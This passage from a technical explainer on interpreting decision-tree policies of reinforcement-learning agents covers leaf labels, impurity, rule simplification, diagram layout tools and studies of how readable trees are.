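| Between the two (centre) | Pushes left or right depending on the pole's angle, its angular velocity and the cart's velocity. |
| Above 0.912 (right) | Pushes left, unless the cart is moving right and the pole leans far right and is turning right. Then it pushes right. |

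Swapping "left" and "right" in the rules for one outer region gives the rules for the other. The task is also unchanged by this swap, so a good policy should be roughly symmetric. Since the training method doesn't force this symmetry, finding it is modest evidence that these subtrees reflect the task rather than accidents of training. If one side had a rule that the other lacked, that rule would be the first place to test the agent.

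Tracing single states would not reveal this, because a state with the cart on the left leads through one subtree and never touches the other. Readers also need to see a whole subtree to understand the "unless" in the table. Written as a chain of tests, the rule for the left region has three leaves marked RIGHT and one marked LEFT, and a single path ends at only one of them.

The symmetry is not exact, because the agent follows the rules for the left region when the cart is at −0.9 but still follows those for the centre at +0.9. An analyst can measure how much such asymmetries matter by replacing each recorded state with its mirror image and counting how often the action does not switch sides.

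The reported size of this tree is ambiguous. Vos and Verwer trained it with a limit of 32 "leaf nodes" and report that the result has only 29 "nodes". They attribute the reduction to a clean-up step that replaces a test with a single leaf when every leaf below it carries the same action. A tree with two branches per test always has one more leaf than it has tests. If 29 counts all the nodes, the tree has 14 tests and 15 leaves. If it counts only the leaves, the tree has 28 tests and 57 nodes. The comparison with a limit on leaves suggests the second reading, but doesn't settle the matter. Both readings are arithmetically possible, because the total number of nodes is always odd and so is 29. The second reading gives nearly twice as many rules as the first, so anyone who reports the size of a tree should state what they counted.

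### What a leaf's label leaves out

In both of these trees, the agent always takes the action shown at the leaf. In a surrogate tree, the label is a summary of what the agent did in the recorded states that ended up there. Suppose 200 recorded states reach a leaf, and the agent went left in 120 of them, went right in 60 and stayed idle in 20. The modal action is "left", so that is the label. Its share is 120 / 200 = 60%, and the Gini impurity of the leaf is

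1 − 0.6² − 0.3² − 0.1² = 0.54

The label is therefore wrong for 80 of the 200 states. The impurity partly reflects how the agent's actions were split among those 80. If the agent had gone right in all of them, the label and its share would be the same, but the impurity would be 0.48, because the leaf would mix two actions instead of three.

A diagram that prints only the action label at each leaf doesn't show how often the agent took that action or how many states the leaf covers. A leaf where the agent went left in 51% of states looks the same as one where it went left in 99%. With two actions, the first leaf has an impurity of about 0.50, the highest possible, and the second about 0.02. Someone using the diagram to predict the agent's action will be right almost every time at the second leaf but only about half the time at the first. The number of states also matters, because a 60% share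 is unreliable if it comes from only five states.

A mixed leaf can have several causes, and querying the agent several times in the same state helps to tell them apart. If its action varies, the agent is choosing partly by chance, and no further test will remove the mixture. If its action in each state is always the same, the tree has grouped together states that the agent treats differently. Another split may separate them, unless the agent responds to something that none of the tree's features captures.

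Labels for continuous actions can mislead, because the usual label is the mean, which may be an action the agent never takes. For example, a leaf might cover states with an obstacle straight ahead, where the vehicle steers 30° left in half the states and 30° right in the other half. The mean is 0°, which would steer the vehicle straight into the obstacle. The modal action would at least be one the agent took. Printing the standard deviation, here 30°, next to the mean would alert the reader that the actions vary widely.

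The same problem arises when software treats the numbers that label separate actions as quantities. *ReShap* includes an imitator that does this, a linear regression that computes one number and rounds it to the nearest valid action. If the evidence is balanced between actions 6 and 8, the result is action 7, which may be an unrelated move. In RoadRunner, a game with 18 actions, this imitator's return fell to almost zero. A tree that averages action numbers at its leaves would have the same flaw.

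### Leaves that carry probabilities

A leaf can also hold a probability for every action, as in Vos and Verwer's trees during training. Their method starts from a single leaf at which every action is equally likely. In each round, it runs the current tree for 10,000 steps, estimates which actions turned out better than expected, and shifts the probabilities towards them. It then fits a new tree to the shifted probabilities. At the end, each leaf keeps only its most probable action.

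Vos and Verwer illustrate rounding with a tree that has one test, whether the pole's angular velocity is at most 0.01. If it is, the agent goes left with probability 0.60 and right with probability 0.40. Otherwise the probabilities are 0.42 and 0.58. After rounding, the leaves are labelled "left" and "right". These labels are accurate because the rounded tree is the agent, which now always goes left in the first leaf, but the diagram no longer shows how weak the preference was. Rounding could also harm performance, so every ten rounds they test a rounded copy of the tree and keep the best one.

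For an agent whose decisions really do vary, it makes more sense to keep the probabilities. *POETREE* (Pace, Chan and van der Schaar, 2022) fits trees to doctors' decisions, such as whether to order a brain scan for a patient with suspected dementia. Two doctors may decide differently about similar patients, and a probability at the leaf records this variation, which a single label would hide. A decision with a low probability at its leaf also stands out as unusual.

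However, the tests in *POETREE* are softer than they appear in the diagram. During training, a test doesn't send a case firmly to one side. It computes a weighted sum of all the features and turns the sum into a probability of taking the right-hand branch:

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*))

Here the *x*s are the features, the *w*s are their weights and *b* is a constant. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of reaching its leaf, and the prediction comes from the most probable leaf. To make a test readable, Pace and colleagues keep only the feature with the largest weight, which reduces the formula to an ordinary threshold on that feature.

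Dropping a feature from a test can send a patient down a different branch. Suppose the weights are 4 and 3 and the constant is −2. For a patient with *x*₁ = 0.4 and *x*₂ = 0.6, the sum is 1.6 + 1.8 − 2 = 1.4, and the probability of going right is 0.80. If we drop the second feature, the test becomes "is *x*₁ above 0.5?", and the same patient goes left. Pace and colleagues can reduce this problem by penalising large weights during training, so that most are close to zero before the simplification. But Vos and Verwer note that hardening soft trees usually lowers performance a good deal, and *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) warns that any such conversion after training creates a mismatch between the policy that was optimised and the one people read.

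Besides action probabilities, a leaf in *POETREE* can contain a prediction of the patient's next measurements and a numerical summary of the patient's history, which becomes an input at the next visit. The same measurements can therefore lead to different leaves at different visits. To trace a path by hand, a reader needs the current measurements and the summary from the previous visit, and the numbers in that summary have no everyday meaning.

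### From a path to a rule

Long paths often test the same feature more than once. Suppose a larger braking tree has a path with these five tests:

speed > 20, obstacle < 60, speed ≤ 50, speed > 35, obstacle < 20

A speed above 35 km/h is always above 20 km/h, and an obstacle within 20 m is always within 60 m, so the reader needs only the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit for each feature. The path therefore reduces to the rule that the agent takes the action at the leaf if the speed is above 35 km/h and at most 50 km/h, and the obstacle is less than 20 m away. The centre region of the CartPoleSwingup tree also has a lower and an upper limit, −0.897 and 0.912.

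The merged rule covers exactly the same states as the path. It needs at most two limits per feature, so a rule for CartPole, which has four features, has at most eight comparisons, even if the path has 30 tests.

### Conditions that a rule can do without

Some conditions that remain after merging are still unnecessary. Rule 2 of the original braking tree was to brake if the speed is 50 km/h or less and an obstacle is less than 20 m away. But under rule 1 a vehicle above 50 km/h brakes too, so any vehicle with an obstacle less than 20 m away brakes, and "obstacle near" is enough. The speed condition is in the rule only because the tree tests speed first. Someone who hears that the vehicle braked because it was slow and the obstacle was near might well conclude that a fast vehicle would not have braked.

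A condition is redundant if, once it is removed from the rule, all the leaves that a state meeting the remaining conditions could reach carry the same action. Conditions are checked one at a time, and each redundant one is removed before the next check. Rule 3, which lets the vehicle accelerate if it is slow and the road is clear, needs both its conditions. Without the speed condition, the rule would also cover a vehicle at 60 km/h on a clear road, which brakes. Without the distance condition, it would cover a vehicle at 40 km/h with an obstacle 10 m ahead, which also brakes. Each check takes one search of the tree, so a computer can shorten the rules of even a large tree quickly.

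Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva studied this redundancy in decision trees in general and showed that a path can be arbitrarily longer than a set of conditions sufficient for its output. Suppose a machine stops if any of its ten warning lights is on, and the tree tests the lights in order. If only the tenth light is on, the path has ten conditions (lights 1 to 9 are off and light 10 is on), but the last one is enough to determine that the machine stops. If there were a thousand lights and only the last was on, 999 of the conditions would be unnecessary.

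A path can also omit a condition that would have been enough on its own. At 60 km/h with an obstacle 10 m ahead, the braking tree reaches its leaf after testing only the speed, but the obstacle alone would also have made the vehicle brake. If we start from both facts and remove any that isn't needed, we are left with either the speed or the obstacle, depending on which we try to remove first. Both explanations are correct, and neither can be shortened. The path includes the speed because the tree tests it first.

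One could also aim for short rules when building the tree. After merging, a rule mentions each feature only once, so the natural measure of its length is the number of different features on the path. It might seem that keeping this number as low as possible would require an extremely deep tree. In fact the cost in depth is limited. Take *n* recorded states with an action for each, and let *D* be the smallest depth of any tree that gives all of them the right action. Then there is a tree that does the same, whose longest rule mentions as few features as any tree allows, and whose depth is at most

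2*D* + log₂ *n*

With 1,024 states and *D* = 6, that is 22 tests.

The proof starts from trees whose tests have a separate branch for every value of a feature. Such a test determines the feature's value, so no path needs to test it again, and the number of tests on a path equals the number of features in its rule. The proof then replaces each test with a series of threshold tests on the same feature, arranged so that the branches most states take need the fewest tests. This increases the number of tests but leaves the features in each rule unchanged. The result guarantees that a suitable tree exists, but CART chooses splits only by impurity and does not search for it. A tree 22 levels deep would also be hard to read as a diagram, so the benefit is for people who read one rule at a time.

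### Common misreadings

The order of the questions in a tree is weak evidence of their importance, though people easily take the top split for the most important cause of the agent's behaviour. In the CartPole tree, the top question is about turning, but it probably decides the action only when the pole is nearly upright. In the CartPoleSwingup tree, the top question is about the cart's position, but throughout the centre region the choice between left and right depends on the pole and the cart's velocity.

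Thresholds look more exact than they are. Vos and Verwer's agent has cuts at −0.897 and 0.912, given to three decimals. It does follow different rules at 0.911 and 0.913, but that doesn't make 0.912 a special place on the track. Since the task is symmetric, the difference between 0.897 and 0.912 most likely comes from the states that training happened to produce. A surrogate's thresholds also depend on gaps in the recordings, and the network the surrogate imitates may have no sharp boundary.

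A surrogate's path is easy to mistake for the agent's reasoning. The notebook page *(Decision, Classification, Regression, Prediction) Trees in Statistics and Machine Learning* (2024) describes trees as extremely useful and highly interpretable, but its author cannot think of a case in which a tree would plausibly be the correct model of the system that produced the data. An agent that is itself a tree is an exception, but a neural network computes its action from all its inputs together, without working through a series of yes-or-no questions.

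A surrogate path such as "speed above 50 km/h: brake" is therefore only a hypothesis about the network. To find out whether speed was the reason, one has to change the speed while keeping everything else the same, and see whether the network's action changes. (Sentences about what would have happened otherwise, known as counterfactuals, can also help to explain trees that are too large to show.)

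### A path through features without names

All these readings assume that the reader knows what the features mean. *ReShap* has a tree for the game Ms. Pac-Man in which nobody does. A neural network first compresses the game's images into 16 numbers, F1 to F16, and the tree tests these numbers. The paper traces one state through it:

| Test | Value in this state | Result |
|---|---|---|
| F13 ≤ 0.81? | 6.81 | no |
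| F7 ≤ 1.97? | 0.00 | yes |
| F11 ≤ 20.08? | 11.71 | yes |

The path ends at a leaf marked "action 7". Anyone who can compare two numbers can follow it and write it as a rule: if F13 is above 0.81, F7 is at most 1.97 and F11 is at most 20.08, take action 7. The rule is short and unambiguous, but readers can't tell from it whether the agent is chasing a pellet or avoiding a ghost.

*ReShap* acknowledges this "semantic opacity" and lists giving the features a meaning as future work. It contrasts the Atari games with LunarLander, where the features are physical quantities such as velocity, angle and leg contact, so people can read the tests directly. The paper also uses a language model to turn its trees into written explanations. These can make a path more pleasant to read, but if nobody has established what F13 measures, a sentence about it either restates the comparison or is a guess.

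The limitation also affects the paper's study with people. Participants could work out the tree's action correctly in all four trials without knowing what the features measured.

To give F13 a meaning, one could compare the game images in which it is high with those in which it is low. If a ghost is close by whenever F13 is high, for example, one could test the hypothesis that F13 tracks the ghost's distance by moving only the ghost in the image. If F13 changes with that distance, the first test could be given a descriptive name, but there is no guarantee that each of the 16 numbers corresponds to one thing a person would recognise.

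## Laying out the diagram

Once the features have names, whoever draws the diagram has to decide where to place each test, how to word it and what to print at the leaves. Drawing software has defaults for each of these, but most of it was designed for trees that sort patients or loan applicants, and the defaults don't always suit a tree that explains an agent's behaviour.

### Direction, sides and labels

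Most tree diagrams grow downwards from the first test. *BaobabView* (van den Elzen and van Wijk, 2011), a tool for building and exploring decision trees, uses this direction instead of a radial layout, which puts the first test in the centre and the leaves around the edge. Left and right can have a meaning in a top-down tree, so the tool always puts lower values of the tested feature to the left of higher ones. Parr and Grover, in *How to visualize decision trees*, also offer a left-to-right layout in their Python library dtreeviz, because some users prefer it and some trees fit better that way.

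"Yes" should always be on the same side, or readers have to check at every test which branch to take. The first drawing of the braking tree follows this rule, but it sends high speeds to the left and large distances to the right. Wording every test as "at most" solves both problems, because "yes" and low values are then always on the left. With the thresholds that CART found in the ten invented records, the tree becomes:

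```
                  speed ≤ 50 km/h?
                 /                \
               yes                 no
               /                    \
      obstacle ≤ 21 m?             BRAKE
       /            \              100%, n = 5
     yes             no
     /                \
   BRAKE           ACCELERATE
   100%, n = 1     100%, n = 4
```

The second line at each leaf gives the number of recorded states and the share of them in which the agent took that action. Readers can quickly see that the rule about obstacles depends on a single recorded state.

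Milborrow (2021), in *Plotting rpart trees with the rpart.plot package*, suggests printing "yes" and "no" at every test, not just the first, for readers new to trees. He thinks trees may be clearest with the full condition on both branches, for example "age < 9.5" on one and "age ≥ 9.5" on the other. In a larger tree this extra text forces the type to shrink, which is one reason his R package doesn't print it by default. Parr and Grover also find "<" and "≥" clearer than "true" and "false".

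Tests should include units, since "speed ≤ 50" means something different in metres per second than in kilometres per hour. Feature names should appear in full. Some of Milborrow's plots harmlessly shorten "male" to "mal", but in CartPole, shortening names to three letters would reduce both the pole's angle and its angular velocity to "ang".

Rounding a threshold can change the rule. Milborrow's package shows two significant digits by default to reduce noise, which would turn the CartPoleSwingup threshold of 0.912 into 0.91. A reader following the diagram for a cart at 0.911 would then take the wrong branch. If a feature has only whole-number values, though, "at least 2.5" means the same as "at least 3", and the package prints the simpler form.

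### What to print at a leaf

Each leaf of a surrogate tree should show the most common action, its share of the leaf's states, and the number of states, for instance "LEFT, 60%, n = 200". The standard Python function, *sklearn.tree.plot_tree*, prints the impurity by default. Parr and Grover object that this takes up space and doesn't help interpretation. The share gives much of the same information as the impurity in a form readers already know.

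The number of states shown in a leaf can mislead if the training data were weighted or resampled. VIPER draws high-stakes states more often, so a leaf for emergencies may show a large count even if the agent rarely reaches it. scikit-learn's counts include any weights used in fitting, which has the same effect. To show how often the agent reaches each leaf, the maker can record new runs, pass their states through the finished tree and print the new counts.

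New recordings also give more accurate shares, for the same reason that fidelity should be measured on separate test data. Milborrow says that arguably the most serious limitation of his package is that it cannot display results on test data. In BaobabView, users can load another dataset and see how it flows through the same tree.

Colour is a natural way to mark the action. It works best on the leaves alone, since tests have no action of their own. Parr and Grover found it confusing that scikit-learn colours some tests but not others. If the actions have an order, the colours can follow it. Milborrow's package, for example, colours a five-step rating from "much worse" to "much better" in reds, oranges, greys, blues and greens. The same scale would suit a vehicle with five levels of acceleration.

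His legend also labels an outcome "unused" if the tree never predicts it. For an agent, this may reveal that the tree never predicts braking.

People can tell only a limited number of colours apart. Parr and Grover's library is limited to ten categories, whereas RoadRunner has 18 actions. Sondag, Meinecke and colleagues (2025) observe in *Cluster-Based Random Forest Visualization and Interpretation* that most drawings of trees and forests rely on colour, which limits how far they scale. Printing the action's name as well keeps the diagram usable for colour-blind readers and in black and white.

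Box size or line width can show how often the agent uses a branch. Parr and Grover make each leaf's size proportional to the number of cases in it, and Milborrow can do the same with line width. He warns that people misjudge the width of slanted lines, so two equally wide branches can look different if one is steeper. This seldom matters because the two branches below a test usually have similar slopes.

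A more serious problem for agents is that a rarely used branch can still be important. If the line at the top is 1 cm wide, a branch that receives one state in a thousand gets a line 0.01 mm wide, which is invisible, and that branch may be the one for emergency braking. A minimum line width, with the true number printed next to the line, keeps such branches visible.

### Merging leaves with the same action

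When two neighbouring leaves carry the same action, a program can merge them and drop the test above them, as Vos and Verwer's clean-up step does. It can repeat this until no such pair remains. Ringer and Tokic merge leaves this way after every pruning step. The policy is unchanged, because every state still gets the same action as before.

However, merging hides any difference in how mixed the two leaves were. *Visualization of Decision Trees based on General Line Coordinates* (Worland, Wagle and Kovalerchuk, 2022) includes a tree with 14 leaves that sorts 699 breast cancer cases into benign and malignant. Two neighbouring leaves are both labelled "benign", but all 19 cases in one were benign and only 6 of the 11 in the other. A merged leaf would show 25 benign cases out of 30, or 83%, and readers couldn't tell that the tree is reliable for one group and little better than a coin toss for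 the other.

A fitting algorithm makes such splits because they reduce impurity. The 30 cases together have a Gini impurity of 0.28, and the split reduces the weighted average to 0.18. The split is useful by this measure, although it doesn't change any predictions. The tree has three pairs of leaves that share a prediction in this way, so merging each pair would leave 11 leaves.

If the tree is the agent and always takes the action at the leaf, merging leaves with the same action is harmless because there is no mixture of actions to hide. In a surrogate, the test removed by merging may mark where the network stops acting consistently. One compromise is to merge only leaves where the action has a similar share. Another is to merge them all and print the range of shares, such as "BRAKE, 55–100%".

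### Showing what pruning will remove

Pruning can also remove branches with different actions, so some states may get a new action. Comparing the diagrams from before and after pruning is tedious, especially if the software moves the remaining boxes to fill the gap. Ringer and Tokic instead print in grey the branches that the next pruning step will remove. Their example is a CartPole tree with eight leaves near the end of pruning. Removing the grey branches leaves six leaves, and the agent performs as well as before.

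The reader can see which tests pruning will remove next and which actions will disappear with them. Ringer and Tokic propose the whole series of trees as a record that people can audit, although they have not tested it on readers. The technique is older. Milborrow's guide includes a short program that animates pruning by redrawing a tree with different nodes greyed out.

### How wide the drawing gets

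Every leaf needs room for its label. If each leaf is 2 cm wide, 16 leaves side by side need 32 cm, slightly more than the long side of an A4 sheet. The 1,024 leaves that Ringer and Tokic allow before pruning would need about 20 m. A balanced tree of that size has only ten levels of tests above the row of leaves, so at 2 cm a row the drawing would be about 20 m wide and 22 cm high.

Drawing the tree from left to right saves space because labels are wider than they are tall. If each leaf takes one line of text, about 0.5 cm high, 16 leaves need 8 cm of height and 1,024 need just over 5 m.

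Software can also pack the boxes more tightly. In one of Milborrow's examples, a tree with ten leaves fits the available space only if the text shrinks to 44% of its normal size. Sliding boxes sideways into empty space raises this to 69%, and moving alternate boxes up or down raises it to 82%, but boxes at the same depth then no longer line up. scikit-learn scales the drawing to fit the available area, so 1,024 leaves side by side across a 30 cm page would get 0.3 mm each.

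A larger sheet or a scrolling screen makes room for a larger tree, but it does not increase how much a reader can understand. On a 20 m wall chart every label would be legible, but the reader would still have 1,024 rules to understand. Even a tree that fits on a sheet of A4 may be hard to follow.

### Other ways to draw the same tree

Several other drawings use the space differently:

| Drawing | What it encodes | With a large tree |
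|---|---|---|
| Box-and-line | Tests and actions as text, connections as lines | Width grows with the number of leaves |
| Flow (Sankey) | Also the number of states, as line width, and their recorded actions, as coloured bands | Main streams stay visible, rare branches become hairlines |
| Icicle plot | Depth as rows, number of states as the width of each cell | Compact, but text no longer fits in narrow cells |
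| Treemap | Branches as nested rectangles, number of states as area | Fits many leaves into a fixed area, but without thresholds |
| Line-coordinate plot | Features as axes, each state as a line across them | Lines overlap when there are many states |

Sondag and colleagues call flow diagrams the dominant approach for single trees. BaobabView's version splits each line into bands, one for each class. Van den Elzen and van Wijk used it to draw an 88-leaf tree that predicts which of 22 parts of the body a tumour started in. Lung and breast tumours formed thick streams that hardly divided, so they were easy to tell apart from the rest. The streams for rectum and stomach tumours were entangled because the tree could barely separate them.

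For an agent, each band would stand for an action in the recordings. If a band in the colour for ACCELERATE flows into a leaf labelled BRAKE, its width shows how often the surrogate brakes where the network accelerates. BaobabView moves branches with few cases to the side of the drawing, on the grounds that they probably reflect noise in the data. With an agent, these branches may also represent rare emergencies.

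An icicle plot has no lines. Each cell lies directly below the cell it came from, and its width is proportional to its number of states. The braking tree looks like this:

```
+-----------------------------------------------------------+
|              all 10 states: speed ≤ 50 km/h?              |
+-----------------------------+-----------------------------+
|  yes, 5: obstacle ≤ 21 m?   |        no, 5: BRAKE         |
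+-----+-----------------------+-----------------------------+
|BRAKE|      ACCELERATE       |
+-----+-----------------------+
```

In an icicle plot, the word BRAKE barely fits in a cell that represents one state in ten. Van den Elzen and van Wijk decided against icicle plots because they wanted to put small charts in every node, and the deeper cells become too narrow to hold them.

Treemaps give up even more text to save space. Kovalerchuk, Dunn and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive Decision Tree Creation and Enhancement with Complete Visualization for Explainable Modeling*, consider them particularly effective for big, complicated trees, but note that they don't show the thresholds. A treemap of an agent's tree could show how much time the agent spends in leaves marked BRAKE, but not under what conditions it brakes.

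Line-coordinate plots show how close each state is to a threshold, which the other drawings leave out. Vehicles travelling at 49 km/h and 20 km/h both take the "yes" branch at the first test of the braking tree, although the faster one is only just below the threshold. Worland and colleagues group the features in pairs and draw a small two-dimensional chart for each pair. Coloured rectangles mark where the tree has reached a decision, and grey ones mark where it needs further tests. Each state appears as a point in every chart, and lines join its points from one chart to the next.

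When Worland and colleagues first plotted all 699 breast cancer cases, so many lines overlapped that they found the plot "not very informative". Rearranging the charts helped. Merging the points in each grey area into one point per class helped more, but it removed the distances from the thresholds. An agent's recording can easily contain 100,000 states, so this kind of plot suits a handful of chosen states better than a whole recording.

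Kovalerchuk and colleagues keep more of the tree's usual shape by turning its branches into axes. Each axis shows one feature and bends at the threshold where the tree splits on it. If a feature runs from 1 to 10 and the threshold is 2.5, the left arm is 1.5 units long and the right arm 7.5. A state is drawn as a curve that crosses the axes at its feature values. A crossing near the bend means that a small change in that feature would send the state down the other branch.

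*RuleMatrix* (2018), which presents a tool for showing rules as a table, notes that there is no consensus on whether rules are best drawn as a tree. Milborrow's package can print a tree as a list of rules, with the percentage of cases that each one covers, and he finds the list sometimes clearer than the plot. A list is easy to search and takes one line per leaf, but readers no longer see which rules share their first tests.

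### Zooming and folding

On a screen, the reader can choose what to look at. In BaobabView, users can zoom, pan, and consult a small overview of the whole tree. They can also fold a subtree into a single node and open it again, highlight the paths of one class, or drag a threshold and see how the distribution of cases changes. Three decision-tree experts who were shown the tool liked it, but van den Elzen and van Wijk left a formal user study for later.

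Other tools reduce the tree to the parts relevant to a particular question. Parr and Grover's library can draw only the path that one case takes. *Tree-View*, a toolkit for large trees, includes a fisheye view, which enlarges the part in focus and shrinks the rest. For models made of many trees, *VisRuler* (Chatzimparmpas, Martins and Kerren, 2021) argues that box-and-line diagrams scale badly to hundreds or thousands of rules. It draws each rule as a point instead, with similar rules close together, so that users can pick out a group and inspect it.

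A reader can mistake a folded subtree for a leaf. In the braking tree, suppose a user folds the question about obstacles. The slow group contains four accelerations and one brake, so the folded node would read "ACCELERATE, 80%". Someone who mistakes it for a leaf will conclude that a slow vehicle accelerates even with an obstacle 5 m ahead. The tree still brakes there, because folding changes only the drawing, whereas pruning at the same point would change the policy.

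Drawing only the top levels, as scikit-learn can do and *ReShap* does in print, carries the same risk. A folded node should therefore look different from a leaf and list every action below it, however rare, as in "3 more rules: ACCELERATE, BRAKE". Even then, checking that the agent never takes a forbidden action under certain conditions requires searching the full tree, including the folded parts.

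## How large a tree people can follow

How large a tree people can follow depends on who they are and what they want to find out. Few experiments have tested this, and most used trees that classify animals or patients, so their results apply only partly to agents.

### Three uses of the same diagram

To trace one state, a reader takes the vehicle's speed and the distance to the obstacle and looks up the action. To predict behaviour in general, the reader answers a question that covers many states, such as what the vehicle does in slow traffic. To find a fault, the reader compares the rules with what the vehicle ought to do, such as never accelerating above 40 km/h.

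Tracing takes one path, however large the tree is. A general prediction takes every leaf that the situations in question can reach. Someone looking for a fault can stop at the first bad leaf, but has to read all of them before concluding that there is none. In a balanced tree, the work grows at very different rates:

| Leaves in the tree | Tests needed to trace one state | Leaves to read before ruling out a fault |
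|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 8 |
| 64 | 6 | 64 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 1,024 |

Tracing takes about three times as long in the largest of these trees as in the smallest, while searching for a fault takes 128 times as long. A tree that is small enough to trace may therefore be far too large to search for faults.

### A survey with 98 questions

Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, asked people 98 questions about trees that sort animals into seven classes, such as mammals, birds and insects. The trees had between 3 and 11 leaves and tested familiar features, such as whether the animal has feathers. Of the 69 participants, 52 answered every question: 26 computing students, 19 data-mining experts and 7 other IT specialists who knew little or nothing about such trees.

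Four of the tasks had right answers:

- **Classify:** use the tree to find the class of an animal described in a table.
- **Explain:** say which of the animal's features would have to change, and which would have to stay the same, for the tree to put it in another class.
- **Validate:** decide whether the tree agrees with a statement, such as that amphibians have a backbone and don't breathe.
- **Discover:** find the property that makes some members of a class unusual, as flightlessness does for birds.

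| Task | Questions | Correct answers | Mean time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | 30 | 97.6% | 17.8 s |
| Explain | 18 | 87.7% | 27.3 s |
| Validate | 23 | 96.0% | 15.9 s |
| Discover | 8 | 72.8% | 25.9 s |

Classifying an animal is the same activity as tracing one state of an agent. Validating is closer to predicting behaviour in general, and discovering is the nearest of the four to finding a fault, because people have to scan most of the tree. (The times for "explain" are partly a matter of mouse clicks, since each answer took several.)

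Experience helped most on the hardest task. Experts and students did equally well at validating, but experts were right more often at explaining (96% versus 83%) and discovering (89% versus 64%). Piltaver and colleagues conclude that surveys using only students could be biased.

### The depth of the answer and the number of leaves

Piltaver and colleagues changed one property of a tree at a time and compared each person's performance before and after. The strongest effect came from what they call question depth, the depth of the deepest leaf needed to answer the question. In the classify task, people took significantly longer to reach a deeper answer in 13 of 18 comparisons and rated the question as significantly harder in 16 of 18. Depth did not affect accuracy in this task, because nearly everyone classified correctly anyway. In the other tasks, accuracy fell as the answer got deeper, but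 the drop was not statistically significant.

Adding leaves elsewhere in the tree also made people slower, except when the answer lay near the top and they could ignore the rest. Piltaver and colleagues accept the number of leaves as a measure of difficulty only when the answer is deep enough in the tree and the tree's tests have more than two branches. CART gives every test two branches, so the timing results are weak support for judging an agent's tree by its leaf count.

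The results differ when people judge the tree as a whole. In a separate task, respondents rated 11 trees with 3 to 10 leaves on a five-point scale from "very easy to comprehend" to "very difficult to comprehend". The average rating had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of leaves, but only 0.57 with depth. In a direct comparison, more than 90% found a tree with 4 leaves more comprehensible than one with 10.

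These findings are compatible because the questions were different. Someone looking up one animal needs to follow only one path through the tree. On the rating scale, people judged whether they could use the tree's knowledge straight away, remember it and explain it to somebody else without looking at the figure, which involves every leaf. The common summary that leaf count matters only in complex trees therefore holds for looking things up, but not for understanding the tree as a whole.

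### Names, layout and negation

Respondents also compared pairs of drawings, on a scale from −3 to 3, where 3 means that one is much more comprehensible than the other and 0 that they are equal:

| Preferred version | Alternative | Average preference |
|---|---|---|
| Graphical tree | Indented plain text | 2.31 |
| 4 leaves | 10 leaves | 1.92 |
| Meaningful names | Meaningless names | 1.54 |
| Shallow branches on the left, deep ones on the right | Random order | 0.56 |

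Layout had the smallest effect of all the visual properties in the survey. Almost half the respondents saw no difference, 42% preferred the ordered layout and fewer than 10% preferred the random one. These figures come from a single question about preference. Piltaver and colleagues did not measure whether the ordered layout made anyone faster or more accurate, and they recommend testing that. The survey is therefore weak support for the claim that layout significantly influences understanding. The question was also about where to place shallow and deep branches, so the advice to put low values on the left remains untested.

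In the validate task, people took longer and made more mistakes when a statement contained a negation, and this effect was larger than that of question depth, leaf count or branching. Branches can contain negations too. The bottom right-hand leaf of the braking tree, for example, applies if an obstacle is *not* within 21 m. Nobody has checked whether negated branches cause the same trouble as negated statements, but if they do, that would be a reason to follow Milborrow's suggestion and print "obstacle > 21 m" on the branch instead of "no".

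### Where the survey's evidence stops

Piltaver and colleagues used only small trees in their survey so that the text stayed readable, and they warn against generalising the results to more complex trees. No tree received an average rating as bad as "difficult to comprehend", so the survey did not identify a size at which people could no longer follow a tree.

Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues had piloted the questions on 18 students and teaching assistants in *Comprehensibility of Classification Trees*. The worst-rated tree averaged 3.83, where 3 stands for "comprehensible" and 4 for "difficult". "Comprehensible" meant that the reader needed the figure for some details and would find the tree hard to remember. "Difficult" meant that, without long study, the reader could use only some of the knowledge in it. None of the trees had more than ten leaves. Even at this size, some readers could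 barely grasp the whole tree, although they could still use it to classify animals.

The animals probably made the task easier than an agent's tree would. Anyone who reads in the table that an animal gives milk can answer "mammal" without consulting the tree. Piltaver and colleagues chose a familiar subject so that differences in knowledge would not distort the results, but readers of an agent's tree may have no such knowledge. In the Ms. Pac-Man tree with features F1 to F16, for instance, readers cannot guess the answer from a name like F13.

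### Tables, rules and readers without training

Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues compared decision tables, trees and rules in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models* (2011). Business students with no experience of any of these formats classified cases, checked statements against a model and judged whether two models were equivalent. The researchers measured the students' accuracy, answering time and confidence.

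Tables came out ahead of trees and rules. As a table, the braking policy looks like this:

| Speed | Obstacle less than 20 m away? | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Above 50 km/h | Either | Brake |
| 50 km/h or less | Yes | Brake |
| 50 km/h or less | No | Accelerate |

Exactly one row of the table applies to each state, just as exactly one path of a tree does, but each feature has its own column, so a reader can compare rules by scanning down it. That may explain the result, though the comparison alone can't show that it does. A table made from a deep tree that tests different features on different branches would have many columns, and most of its cells would contain "either".

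In an earlier study by Allahyari and Lavesson, fifty students looked at pairs of models and said which they understood better. The results favoured trees over rules. The study recorded only the students' opinions, whereas Huysmans and colleagues also recorded performance. Neither experiment supports a general claim that trees are the most readable format.

Some people don't want even a small tree. *EUCA* (2021), a project on explanations for people without technical training, showed participants a tree with two features and two levels, which can have at most four leaves. One participant called trees "the most logical one" among the explanations, but others thought this tree unnecessary on the opening screen. One compared it to a computer program, and another said it would be hard to explain to family because it was not in natural language. Several wanted to see only the branch that applied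 to their own case, such as their house's path through a tree that predicts prices.

Researchers often recruit people who are already comfortable with trees. The questionnaire in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) assumes some familiarity with decision trees and tells participants to answer only from the structure of the model, even if it doesn't match reality. Those instructions suit a test of whether people can read the diagram, but operators checking an agent have to use their own knowledge to notice where the tree differs from what a sensible driver or pilot would do.

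### Learning a tree by heart

An operator may also have to predict an agent without a diagram at hand. In a similar problem in medicine, Cohen Arbiv, Lovat and colleagues (2024) used decision trees to train people to recognise cases in which doctors should test for cancer (*Optimizing Decision Trees for Enhanced Human Comprehension*). More rules convey more knowledge, but too many overload the learner, so they looked for the most useful subset.

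The trees' characteristics correlated with how well people understood them. Cohen Arbiv and colleagues used these results to train a model that predicts how well people will understand a given tree, then used the model to select trees for a second subject, Crohn's disease. People's understanding and classifications both improved significantly with the selected trees.

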